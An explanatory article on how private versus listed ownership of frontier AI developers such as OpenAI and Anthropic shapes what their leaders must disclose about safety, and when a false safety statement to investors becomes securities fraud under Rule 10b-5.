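# Private ownership of AI developers and what their leaders must disclose about safety

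## Which AI developers are private, and what kinds of safety statement they make

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anyone can buy shares in some of them on a stock exchange, including Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and, since November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, still sells its shares privately to investors it selects. US securities law requires a company with publicly traded shares to publish its accounts, main risks and major events, and investors can sue its leaders over what it publishes. A private company of any size has to disclose almost none of this to the general public. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in April 2026 that its valuation would place it among the 15 biggest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed US companies, according to ABC News'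 *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

The difference matters for AI safety because a developer usually knows more than any outsider about what its models can do and how well its safeguards work. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what the developer and its leaders choose or are required to tell them.

### What separates a private company from a reporting company

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually carries a claim on the profits and a vote to elect the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Companies may issue several classes of share with unequal votes, and Anthropic has gone further with this than most. According to The Tech Portal, its seven co-founders together hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the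 company, holds a single Class T share that elects four of the seven directors. Members of the public who buy Class A shares cannot outvote either holder.

A private company has neither listed its shares on an exchange nor registered them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares and other securities. It may still have thousands of investors. A reporting company must file annual reports, quarterly reports and prompt reports of certain major events with the SEC, which publishes them online. Most companies become reporting companies by listing their shares, but a company with enough shareholders on its register becomes one without listing. Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) noted that listing would expose SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to scrutiny they had not faced as private firms.

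Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI gives some idea of how much this changes. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic, in a filing of 2 November 2026, gave its third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion and its operating loss as $567 million, and disclosed about $895.4 billion of committed purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. OpenAI's operating loss for its most recent quarter, about $13.5 billion, became public through Financial Times reporting, cited in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). OpenAI volunteered to the newspaper that its annualized revenue had grown by more than 70 per cent in the third quarter, but it was free to leave out other figures.

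OpenAI was also free to choose how it measured revenue. Its annualized figure adds income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), so readers cannot compare it directly with the revenue in Anthropic's filing.

Private developers also generally don't have to report major events to the SEC. In September 2025 Anthropic, then private, agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had allegedly copied, Mint reported. A reporting company would probably have had to disclose an agreement of that size, in its next quarterly report at the latest. Anthropic did not have to, and the terms became public because the settlement went before a federal court.

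A company planning an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, files a registration statement on the SEC's Form S-1. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which covers the business, its accounts, who controls it, and the risk factors, which describe what could make the investment lose value. When the rocket company SpaceX went public in June 2026, a few months after buying Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, its prospectus showed that it had lost $4.3 billion in the first quarter of the year, according to KIOS's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026).

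Companies may first submit the registration statement as a confidential draft. SEC staff can read and comment on the draft, but the public cannot read it until the company publishes it ahead of marketing the shares. The company remains private in the meantime. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had submitted a draft, and said it might wait a while because some of the things it wanted to do, which it did not name, were "likely easier as a private company". By September its chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling Fortune that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December, Exame wrote, OpenAI was working towards going public in the first half of 2027.

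Being private is separate from being a public benefit corporation, though readers often confuse the two. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but OpenAI is private and Anthropic is listed. The form changes what directors must weigh, but not what the company must file with the SEC.

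### Who owned the main developers in December 2026

Outside the United States, some AI developers are listed and others are private. Two Chinese developers, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* describes them as the only listed Chinese "pure plays", meaning companies with little business besides AI models. Alibaba and Xiaomi train competing models inside much larger listed groups. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun were still private after Anthropic's listing, though all three were weighing or preparing share sales, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). Europe's leading developer, the French start-up Mistral, raised €3 billion from private investors in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according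 to its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

| Developer | Owner or legal form | Status in December 2026 | Files reports with the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Private; confidential draft S-1 announced 8 June 2026 | No |
| Anthropic (US) | Public benefit corporation; co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote | Listed on Nasdaq, 19 November 2026 | Yes |
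| xAI (US) | Part of SpaceX, where Musk holds roughly 85% of the vote | SpaceX listed on Nasdaq, 12 June 2026 | Through SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind (UK and US) | Part of Alphabet | Alphabet listed on Nasdaq | Through Alphabet |
| Meta (US) | Develops its models in-house | Listed on Nasdaq | Yes |
| Reflection AI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab (US) | Venture-funded start-ups | Private in 2025; no later listing known | None known |
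| Mistral (France) | Venture-funded start-up | Private | No |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, StepFun (China) | Start-ups | Private; share sales under consideration or in preparation | No |
| ByteDance (China) | Owner of TikTok | Private in 2025; no later listing known | None known |
| Z.AI, MiniMax (China) | Independent companies | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 | No; Hong Kong's rules apply |
| Alibaba (China) | Develops its models in-house | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Yes, on the terms for foreign companies |

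The two Hong Kong companies fit neither of the American categories. They publish accounts and announcements under Hong Kong's listing rules, so they are hardly private in the ordinary sense, but they do not have to file periodic reports with the SEC.

xAI and Google DeepMind need a different caution. The reporting company in each case is the parent, and the parent has to report what is material, which means likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision about the parent's own shares. A failed safety test could be the most important event of the year inside an AI laboratory and still be small beside the advertising revenue of Alphabet. It would be harder to call the same test immaterial at Anthropic, which sells little besides its models. A listing somewhere up the chain of ownership therefore tells us less about an AI unit than a listing of the developer itself.

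Among the very largest American developers, OpenAI is now the main one still privately owned. Exame reported that at the start of December it was seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, many times that of Mistral. The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push* describes Reflection AI as a US rival to Mistral. Reflection AI had announced its own model only in October. The Chinese entries in the table may change soonest, since Moonshot AI was heading for a Hong Kong listing in the first quarter of 2027 and DeepSeek was considering a listing in early 2027.

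### Facts, forecasts and promises about safety

A safety statement is anything a developer or its leader says about the dangers, capabilities or safeguards of its AI. These statements differ in what would make them false, which affects how far anyone can hold the speaker to them.

Some safety statements are statements of fact, such as "the model failed this test". Altman made one on 16 May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and testing GPT-4 before releasing it. OpenAI was private then, as it is now. The claim was either true or false when he made it, and the company's records would show which. Outsiders could check part of it, since OpenAI had published that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and had released the model in March 2023, which left enough time for six months of testing. Those dates don't show how thorough the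 testing was. Altman called it "extensive", which is partly a matter of opinion.

Opinions and forecasts are harder to assess. In a well-known example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Axios AI + DC Summit in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. Mint reported that he meant outcomes that could destabilise societies, threaten human existence or involve severe misuse. He put the chance of a highly positive result at 75 per cent.

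Anthropic was private when Amodei said this, and no securities rule required him to say it, to explain how he had arrived at the number or to update it later. No single outcome could prove the number wrong. A 25 per cent chance of catastrophe still means that AI is more likely to turn out well, Mint's account gives no date by which the catastrophe would have to happen, and the outcomes on Amodei's list vary considerably in severity. His statement could still have been false if he did not believe the figure, or misleading because of something he knew about Anthropic's models, but an outsider would need his private messages or the company's test results to find out. Fourteen months later Anthropic had to describe the risks of AI in a prospectus, where it could be held legally liable for what it wrote.

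Promises are statements about what the speaker will do, such as "we will not release this until it passes". Amodei made one on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In a message reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote, "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", and said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He added that Anthropic would not give in to business or political pressure.

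The head of a listed company made this promise, but its wording would be just as hard to enforce against a private company. Amodei didn't name a test that a model must pass or an outside body that must agree, so Anthropic decides when it has enough confidence. A promise to withhold a model until a named laboratory had published a named result would be much easier to check. Even then, a broken promise is not necessarily a lie, because the speaker may have meant it at the time and changed course later.

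One document can contain all three kinds of statement, so it makes sense to sort them sentence by sentence. In the same message, for example, Amodei forecast that "the most difficult safety work lies ahead of us".

### What private status leaves in place

Private companies are exempt from most of the duty to publish accounts, risks and certain events on a schedule. They still have a duty not to deceive investors whenever someone buys or sells a security, because the SEC's general rule against fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers any security, listed or not.

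A private developer's leader can therefore often stay silent about safety, whether the matter is a fact, a forecast or a promise. If a model fails a dangerous-capability test, securities law does not require OpenAI to disclose the result publicly. Listed companies may also withhold much information, unless a reporting rule requires it or omitting it would make their earlier statements misleading. But if an OpenAI executive told investors in the $20 billion round that the model had passed, knowing this was false, and the result was material to their decision, the fraud rule would apply much as it would to an Anthropic executive. Members of the public who had bought no shares could not sue under that rule, even if the model later harmed them.

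## How a developer can raise billions without reporting to the public

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors at a valuation of $852 billion, without having to publish a prospectus or taking on any new duty to report to the SEC. SpaceX had to publish a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in June, though it raised only $75 billion. The Securities Act of 1933 governs the sale of shares, and a separate law, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, governs what a company must keep publishing afterwards.

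### Selling shares without a prospectus

Section 5 of the 1933 Act forbids a company from selling securities until a registration statement has taken effect. Congress passed the Act after the stock market crash of 1929 so that buyers would see a company's accounts and risks before they paid. The ban covers companies of every size, and a company that does not want to register must qualify for an exemption.

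The Act exempts sales by a company "not involving any public offering", but does not define a public offering. The Supreme Court set a test in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), a case about an animal feed company that had sold shares to its staff, including an electrician and a stenographer. The court held that the exemption depends on whether the buyers can "fend for themselves", which staff could not do if they lacked the information that registration would have given them.

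That test was hard to apply in advance. In 1982 the SEC adopted Regulation D, whose Rule 506 sets conditions that a company can check before it sells. Rule 506(b) lets the company sell to any number of accredited investors, and to up to 35 others who understand the investment, as long as it does not advertise. Rule 506(c) lets it advertise, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this. Neither version caps the amount raised, so a $122 billion round can qualify. Sales to investors abroad have a separate exemption.

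An accredited investor is one the SEC presumes can manage without a prospectus. Most large institutions qualify. Individuals generally need an income of $200,000 a year, or $300,000 jointly with a spouse or partner, or a net worth above $1 million, according to Legal 500's *SEC Proposes Rule Changes And Seeks Comments On Additional Accredited Investor Pathways* (2026).

If every buyer is accredited, Rule 506 does not prescribe what the company must tell them. The company must still send the SEC a notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The SEC publishes the form, but it contains little beyond the names of executives and directors, the exemption the company relied on and the amount it sold, with no financial statements or risk factors. Companies raised nearly $2.4 trillion under Regulation D in 2025, about four times as much as in 2009.

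Many employees are not accredited investors, so a developer that pays its staff partly in shares needs a further exemption. Rule 701 provides one, but only for companies that are not yet reporting companies. In any 12 months the company may issue staff shares worth up to $1 million, 15 per cent of its total assets or 15 per cent of the outstanding shares of that class, whichever is greatest. If a company worth $852 billion had a single class of shares, the third limit would be almost $128 billion. A company that issues more than $10 million worth in 12 months must give the employees concerned risk factors and recent accounts, but it does not have to publish them.

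The SEC has recently been making private fundraising easier. In March 2025 its staff accepted that a company using Rule 506(c) could treat a high minimum investment, such as $200,000 for an individual, as the main evidence that a buyer is accredited. On 30 September 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for public comment on letting people qualify by holding certain professional credentials, such as an accountant's licence, or by passing an exam. Anyone aged 18 or over could sit the exam, which would have about 75 multiple-choice questions, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Considers Expansions to the Definition of Accredited Investor*.

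The argument for the change is that wealth is a poor measure of financial understanding. Mayer Brown's *Proposed Expansions To The Accredited Investor Definition For Natural Persons* (2026) quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asking why the rules should exclude a finance professor earning $100,000 while presuming that people who inherit wealth are better qualified. The SEC was requesting comment, not issuing new rules, though a broader revision of the exemptions was also on its agenda.

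### Counting the owners

A company can use these exemptions repeatedly, but section 12(g) of the 1934 Act could eventually force it to report. A company must register its shares with the SEC if, on the last day of its financial year, it has more than $10 million in total assets and a class of shares with either 2,000 holders of record or 500 holders of record who are not accredited investors. Registration makes it a reporting company even if it never lists on an exchange. OpenAI is far above the asset limit, so only its number of holders matters.

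The company checks the count once a year, at the end of its financial year, and then has 120 days to register. If its financial year ends in December and it gains its 2,000th holder in February 2027, it does not have to file until late April 2028, about 14 months later. It counts the holders of each class of shares separately, where a class means shares with substantially similar character and rights.

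But large companies stay private mainly because of how "holder of record" is defined. Suppose a developer with a single class of shares has sold them to 300 investment funds and paid 1,500 employees partly in shares under Rule 701. A pooled vehicle, an entity that gathers money from many people (here 5,000) to make one investment, also owns shares.

| Owners | Actual number | Holders of record today | Holders of record before the 2012 change |
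|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Employees paid in shares | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Investors in the pooled vehicle | 5,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6,800 | 301 | 1,801 |
| Level at which reporting starts | | 2,000, or 500 not accredited | 500 |

The SEC's counting rule, Rule 12g5-1, treats a corporation, partnership, trust or other organization as one person (*Definition of securities “held of record”*, eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations). The pooled vehicle and each fund therefore count once, however many people have invested in them. The company may also leave out employees who received their shares as pay in an exempt offering. So the 6,800 owners count as 301 holders of record, and the developer could sell to almost 1,700 more funds before it had to report.

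Under the older law, the same developer would have been a reporting company. The limit was 500 holders of record, accredited or not, according to a 2012 study by SEC staff, and employees who owned shares counted towards it. Google and Facebook came up against that limit before they listed. The SEC (2007) exempted employee stock options at non-reporting companies, but not the shares employees received by exercising them. The JOBS Act of April 2012 raised the limit to its present level and excluded employees' shares from the count.

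The exclusion of staff shares matters mainly for the limit of 500 investors who are not accredited. If our developer had to count all 1,500 employees, its total would be 1,801, still below 2,000. But if a third of those employees were not accredited, it would reach 500 and have to register. The SEC's proposed exam could also help large companies stay private, because a shareholder who passed it would still count towards the 2,000 but no longer towards the 500.

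An employee who leaves the company can keep the shares without adding to the count, but if she sells them to an outsider, the buyer becomes a new holder of record. This gives a company that wants to stay private a reason to control resales, besides wanting to know who its owners are. While Anthropic was private, some people who thought they owned its shares learned that it regarded any transfer it had not explicitly approved as potentially void, according to the Mint column *How Anthropic's equity confusion among investors could’ve been avoided*.

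The legal form of a holding can determine whether a developer has to register, even when the same people have the same money at stake. If the 5,000 people had each held shares through a separate account at a custodian, a firm that looks after investments for others, each account would count as a separate holder of record, according to PwC's *How is the number of record holders determined under Rule 12g5-1?*. The developer would then have 5,300 holders and would have to register.

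### When the anti-evasion rule applies

Under an exception to the counting rule, a company must count the people behind an arrangement if it knows, or has reason to know, that the form in which they hold its shares is "used primarily to circumvent" the reporting requirement. If the exception applied to the pooled vehicle, the total would again be 5,300.

Whether the exception applies depends largely on the word "primarily". It probably does not apply if an independent manager set up the vehicle to earn fees from people who could not afford the developer's minimum investment, because that is an ordinary commercial purpose. If instead the developer had 2,100 direct shareholders and its lawyers moved 300 of them into a new partnership a week before the end of the financial year, it would be hard to give any reason other than avoiding the count. A more difficult case is a developer that directs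 all small investors to a vehicle to shorten its share register. A shorter register saves work but also keeps the count down, and the SEC would have to show that avoiding the count was the main purpose.

The issue became prominent in January 2011, when Goldman Sachs planned a vehicle for its wealthy clients to invest in Facebook. After heavy press coverage, Goldman restricted the offer to clients outside the United States. Congress then told the SEC to examine whether it needed stronger powers against evasion. SEC staff concluded in October 2012 that the existing powers were adequate, according to Holland & Knight's *JOBS Act Section 504 Report on Authority to Enforce Exchange Act Rule* (2012). The staff thought the higher limit might give companies less reason to evade it, but said it was too early to assess the effect.

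That conclusion gives limited reassurance. The staff acknowledged that evasion is difficult to detect at the outset, and the SEC and private litigants had rarely invoked the exception, so companies and courts had little precedent to guide them. Outsiders also cannot tell how near OpenAI is to 2,000 holders, or how many people have invested in it through vehicles, because it does not publish its share register.

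### What a private developer never files

A company that stays below the threshold, and has not listed or made a registered offering, does not file the documents set out in the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024). The main ones are:

- an annual report on Form 10-K, with audited accounts and risk factors
- quarterly reports on Form 10-Q
- reports on Form 8-K of specified events, often within four business days, including major agreements, changes of control and the departure of directors or top executives
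- proxy statements, which give shareholders information before they vote, for example on who should sit on the board and what executives earn
- certifications by the chief executive and finance chief of the financial and certain other information in the annual and quarterly reports

The SEC did not design these documents for AI safety, and its examples of events that trigger an 8-K do not include a failed safety test. The documents would still give the public information about how a developer is run. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it announced the decision on the company's website, but no SEC rule required it to tell the public. The certifications also matter for leaders in particular, because each of the two executives must personally sign them.

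Reporting companies may soon publish less. In 2026 the SEC proposed letting them report every six months instead of every quarter, and in May it also proposed lighter rules on public offerings and reporting, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Reforms To Registered Offerings And Public Company Reporting*. The Mint column objected that regulators should seek fuller reports from private companies, because more and more ordinary savers were finding ways to invest in them.

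Investors in a private company negotiate for information instead. In the United States, they often start from the model investors' rights agreement of the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body. It gives "major investors", those who hold more than an agreed number of shares, annual and quarterly accounts, a budget and a right to inspect the company's books. Some investors also get a board seat or the right to send an observer to board meetings. Investors have to keep what they learn confidential.

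This can leave a large investor in OpenAI better informed about its finances than an ordinary shareholder in a listed company. Small investors may get almost nothing, particularly if they invested through a vehicle whose manager receives the information for them. The model agreement covers financial information but not safety test results. An investor putting in several billion dollars could ask for those results too, but would normally have to keep them confidential, even from people an unsafe model might harm.

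### Why OpenAI says it is waiting

OpenAI did not explain in June which of its plans would be easier as a private company. In September, Altman said that safety made it an "ill-advised moment" to go public.

A reasonable argument supports Altman's explanation. A developer that holds back a model for more testing gives up the revenue from it while still paying for staff and computing power. If the developer is listed, its next quarterly report will show the shortfall and its share price may fall. Employees paid in shares then lose money, and shareholders demand to know when the delay will end. The head of a private developer can explain the same delay in confidence to a limited number of large investors, and the company has no daily share price that could fall.

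I think this argument is right about the share price but overstates how free OpenAI is.

OpenAI's latest reported quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion. If its cash spending roughly equals that loss, it would use up $122 billion in a little over two years, and by December it was seeking up to $20 billion more. A company that has to return to investors this often cannot ignore them, and they can press for a release in private as easily as shareholders can in public. Going public doesn't have to give outsiders control either. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, kept a majority of the votes when it went public.

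A private developer can also stay silent about why it delayed a model or ended the delay early. Outsiders would like private developers to use their freedom to slow down, but securities law gives outsiders no way to check whether they do. Outsiders can't check Altman's explanation either. He may well have meant it, but the evidence that would support it is inside the company.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. By December, according to press reports, it was behind its internal revenue targets and investors were resisting a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A prospectus would show its losses to every potential buyer, and a weak first day of trading would set a lower public price for the whole company. Much of this reporting came after Altman's remark in September, so it cannot show what he was thinking then. But safety and commercial interest both favored waiting, so the delay is poor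 evidence for either motive.

### Whether size should trigger reporting

Legal scholars were arguing about very large private companies well before OpenAI became one, partly over whom the reporting rules should serve. If the rules exist only for investors, OpenAI's position is fairly easy to defend, because its large investors can bargain for the information they want. But Donald Langevoort and Robert Thompson argued in *"Publicness" in Contemporary Securities Regulation after the JOBS Act* (2013) that reporting duties also reflect a demand that large and powerful enterprises be open and accountable to society, and that the number of holders of record is a poor way to identify such enterprises.

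The invented developer in the worked count would have 301 holders whether it was worth $1 billion or $1 trillion, which supports their second point. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, suggested in 2021 that the SEC reconsider how companies count their holders, because the number on the register often has no meaningful relationship to the number of actual investors. Her suggestion would extend public reporting to companies with many investors behind a few registered names, but not to a developer that raised $122 billion from 50 institutions investing only their own money.

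A rule based on company size would require large AI developers to report to the public. In *Regulating Unicorns* (2016), Jennifer Fan argued that the law should require some disclosure from "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least $1 billion. In 2022 Senator Jack Reed introduced the Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act, which would have made a private company report if its shares, excluding those held by insiders, were worth $700 million, or if it had $5 billion in revenue and 5,000 employees. Congress did not pass it. OpenAI would exceed the $700 million threshold hundreds of times over, but that threshold would also cover many young companies for which the cost of reporting is a burden. Valuation is also an awkward measure because a private company has no market price and its valuation comes from the terms of its last funding round.

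Elizabeth Pollman's *Private Company Lies* (2020) argued that large private companies face strong pressure to mislead and little outside scrutiny, and that the resulting harm can affect employees and others, not only wealthy investors. It called for more public oversight and enforcement, including of the fraud rule that already covers private companies. That would help if a developer's leader deceived investors about safety, but would do little if the leader said nothing.

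In *Unicorniphobia* (2023), Alexander Platt rejected much of the case for new duties. He doubted that critics had shown that being private makes large start-ups more dangerous, and he doubted that using securities law to push them into the public markets would make them behave better. His doubt about the remedy has some force for AI, because reports to the SEC cover what is material to investors, and a danger that falls mainly on other people may not be.

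His objection is weaker against a rule that requires reports but not a listing, as section 12(g) already does. If such a rule applied to companies above a certain size, OpenAI would have to publish its accounts, risk factors and major events, along with its executives' certifications, but its shares could stay off the exchange. It would still be mostly protected from a daily share price, which is the best part of the argument for staying private. Competitors and the press would see its results every quarter, which would put some pressure on it. The extra cost would be modest for a company of its size, especially one that has already submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC.

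## When a false safety statement by a private developer is securities fraud

Private developers and their leaders must still obey Rule 10b-5, the fraud rule that the SEC adopted in 1942. It applies to "any person", according to eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*.

Winship (2020) recounts in *Private Company Fraud* how the rule came to cover unlisted shares. An early draft of the statute behind the rule covered only securities registered on a national exchange, and the drafters later added securities "not so registered". The commissioners then approved the rule with so little discussion that "we are against fraud, aren't we?", from Sumner Pike, was the only remark an SEC lawyer who was there remembered.

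An investor who has lost money can sue under the rule, the SEC can bring a civil case, and the Justice Department can prosecute willful violations. The SEC, but not investors, can also sue under section 17(a) of the Securities Act. Section 17(a)(2) covers anyone who obtains money through a materially false or misleading statement when selling securities, even if the speaker was only careless.

| What must be proved | Investor, Rule 10b-5 | SEC, Rule 10b-5 | SEC, section 17(a)(2) |
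|---|---|---|---|
| The statement was false or misleading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It was material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The speaker knew or was reckless | Yes | Yes | No; carelessness is enough |
| It was connected with a share sale | Yes, and the investor must have bought or sold | Yes | Yes, with an offer or sale |
| The investor relied on it | Yes | No | No |
| It caused a loss | Yes | No | No |

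Suppose the chief executive of a private developer says, "Our model cannot help build a biological weapon," but she has read the results of the company's own tests, in which the model gave testers usable help with several of the hardest steps.

### Facts, half-truths and silence

Her sentence is a statement of fact, and the tests contradict it. Because she said "cannot" without qualification, she has little room to argue. If she had said that the model gives no "significant" help, a court would have to decide what she meant by "significant" and which experts to believe. Real cases would rarely be as clear as hers. A test might show that the model helps a novice slightly more than a search engine does, and people inside the company might disagree about whether that counts.

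She could also mislead investors without saying anything untrue. If the model had not passed its tests for biological risks and she told investors only that the company had run them before release, they would naturally assume it had passed. Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths like this.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that silence about something a company was required to disclose does not support an investor's claim under this part of Rule 10b-5 unless it makes something the company did say misleading. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a high-sulfur fuel oil, and its offering documents did not discuss a coming international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel. Its shares fell 41 per cent after it announced that customers had contracted for less storage. Investors argued that SEC reporting rules had required it to discuss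 the limit.

A private developer lacks even the reporting duty that Macquarie had, so its silence about biological risks is usually not fraud under this rule. The main exception is for people who owe the other party to a trade a duty to speak. For example, if the chief executive sold her own shares while hiding the failed test, she could be liable for insider trading, even though the shares are unlisted.

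The ruling also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise developers to publish less about safety. Omissions could make many statements in a detailed safety report misleading, and a developer that publishes nothing avoids that risk.

### Opinions, forecasts and vague praise

The leading case on statements of opinion involved Omnicare, a pharmacy company that said in a registration statement that it believed it was obeying the law. Investors sued after the government accused it of breaking anti-kickback rules. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere statement of pure opinion is not an untrue statement of fact, even if investors can later prove the belief wrong (quoted in Courthouse News).

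The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held in *Omnicare* that an opinion can mislead investors if it implies something untrue about the speaker's inquiry or knowledge. If a chief executive says "we believe our model is safe", investors will probably assume that somebody has tested it. The statement could mislead them if nobody has, or if she overruled the only team that did. But the court added that an opinion is not misleading just because the speaker knows of some fact against it, so one worrying test result among 50 reassuring ones would probably not make the statement misleading.

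*Omnicare* interpreted section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers registration statements, and a private developer has none in effect. But lower courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5. They include the federal appeals courts that cover New York, in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), and California, in *City of Dearborn Heights v. Align Technology* (2017). Sanofi had expressed optimism that a drug would be approved without disclosing that regulators had repeatedly criticized the design of its trials. The court found this lawful, partly because sophisticated investors would expect regulators to raise concerns. A developer's investors might likewise expect some safety tests to go badly, which would help a leader who had expressed general confidence.

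Much the same reasoning applies to forecasts, such as Amodei's 25 per cent estimate, though private developers lack one protection that listed ones have. A 1995 law shields many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but only if the company already reports to the SEC. A private company has to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine that warnings specific enough to address the risk can stop a forecast from being misleading.

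Some statements, which lawyers call puffery, are too vague to support a fraud claim. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim over a health insurer's generic statements about integrity and compliance because no reasonable investor would have relied on them. A claim over "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" would probably fail for the same reason.

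Context can make general assurances more than puffery. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine, investors sued the company over its statements about mine safety, which it had supported with injury figures. A federal court in West Virginia let the suit proceed in 2012. An AI developer that presents safety as its main difference from competitors, and publishes test scores to support this, looks more like Massey than Cigna.

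### Promises, and the pledge that Anthropic dropped

A promise is also a statement about what the speaker intends at the time. In *Wharf v. United International Holdings* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a Hong Kong company, Wharf, violated Rule 10b-5 by selling an option to buy 10 per cent of its cable television business while secretly intending never to honor it. If Wharf had meant to honor the option and later changed its mind, it might have broken the contract, but it would not have committed this fraud.

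Anthropic's decision to drop a safety pledge is a useful test of the distinction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, while still private, Anthropic removed that commitment, arguing that pausing on its own would do little good if competitors continued.

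To prove fraud, an investor who bought shares in the meantime would have to show that Anthropic's leaders never meant to keep the pledge, or had already decided to drop it when they presented it to the investor as firm. Showing only that the pledge was gone would not be enough. The published policy included an amendment procedure, so investors had notice that it might change.

The timing would still interest his lawyer, because Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in the same month. Rewriting such a policy takes time, so the company's leaders were presumably considering the change while investors were deciding whether to buy. Considering a change is not the same as deciding on it, but if an executive had assured an investor that the pledge was secure when an advanced draft already omitted it, the assurance could have been a half-truth. There is no public evidence that anyone gave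 such an assurance.

An investor who sued over a dropped pledge to pause would also struggle to show a loss. A developer that no longer has to pause can release models sooner, which may make its shares more valuable. Some investors could have valued the pledge because it attracted staff and customers, but the public had more reason than shareholders to want a pause.

### What the speaker knew and what the investor did

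The other elements apply to all three kinds of statement. Rule 10b-5 requires an intent to deceive or, in the lower courts, serious recklessness. Our invented chief executive had read the results, so she knew the truth. If only the head of safety had read them, the chief executive's claim might have been honest, though repeating it without asking him could be reckless. Courts disagree about when a company is liable if the employee who made the statement didn't know the truth but another employee did.

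It is also hard for an outsider to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false. An investor's complaint must state facts that support a strong inference of intent, but he normally cannot demand the company's documents, including the test results, until a judge has accepted the complaint. Unless someone leaks them or he negotiated a right to see them, he may never obtain the evidence he needs. The SEC, however, can issue subpoenas during an investigation, before it has accused anyone.

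The chief executive's sentence would probably be material, because a model that can help build a biological weapon could expose its developer to lawsuits, new regulation or a delayed release. She might answer that the same result showed the model was highly capable in biology, which made it more valuable to drug companies. That argument would be more useful for disputing the size of any loss than for showing that investors did not care about the result.

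Since *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), only people who bought or sold securities can sue under the rule. Someone who already owned shares, heard the false claim and decided to keep them has no case. Employees may also be unable to sue. *Private Company Lies* (Pollman, 2020) cites decisions holding that employees who had received stock options but had not bought or sold any shares could not sue.

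Listed and private companies differ most in how investors prove reliance. Courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements, so investors can sue together without each showing that he heard the false statement. Unlisted shares have no such price, so each investor must show that the statement influenced his own decision. Pollman notes that an investor in a private sale may have documents from it that help him do this. But those documents may also contain a clause in which he agreed that he was relying only on the written terms, and the developer would use it against him if the false statement had been oral.

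The investor must then show that the falsehood caused his loss. The Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that paying an inflated price is not enough. Investors in a listed company can point to a fall in the share price when the truth came out. If the company is private, they may have to wait for the next funding round and show that its valuation fell because of the failed test rather than changes in revenue or competition.

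### One sentence in three settings

Whether the chief executive's sentence is fraud depends heavily on who hears it and what they do next.

| Setting | Investors who bought shares | SEC | Public with no shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch to investors | Strong claim, if they lost money | Strong case | No claim |
| Podcast during a funding round | Claim for buyers who can show that they relied on it | Possible case | No claim |
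| The same podcast, but the buyers had the true results | No claim | Weak case | No claim |

In the pitch, fund managers who are deciding whether to invest ask her about biological risk, she gives her answer, and they buy shares. The connection between her answer and a share sale is obvious, and the managers' notes of the meeting would help show that they relied on it. If the results later leak and the shares lose value, the managers can sue both her and the company, and the SEC can bring a case even before anyone loses money.

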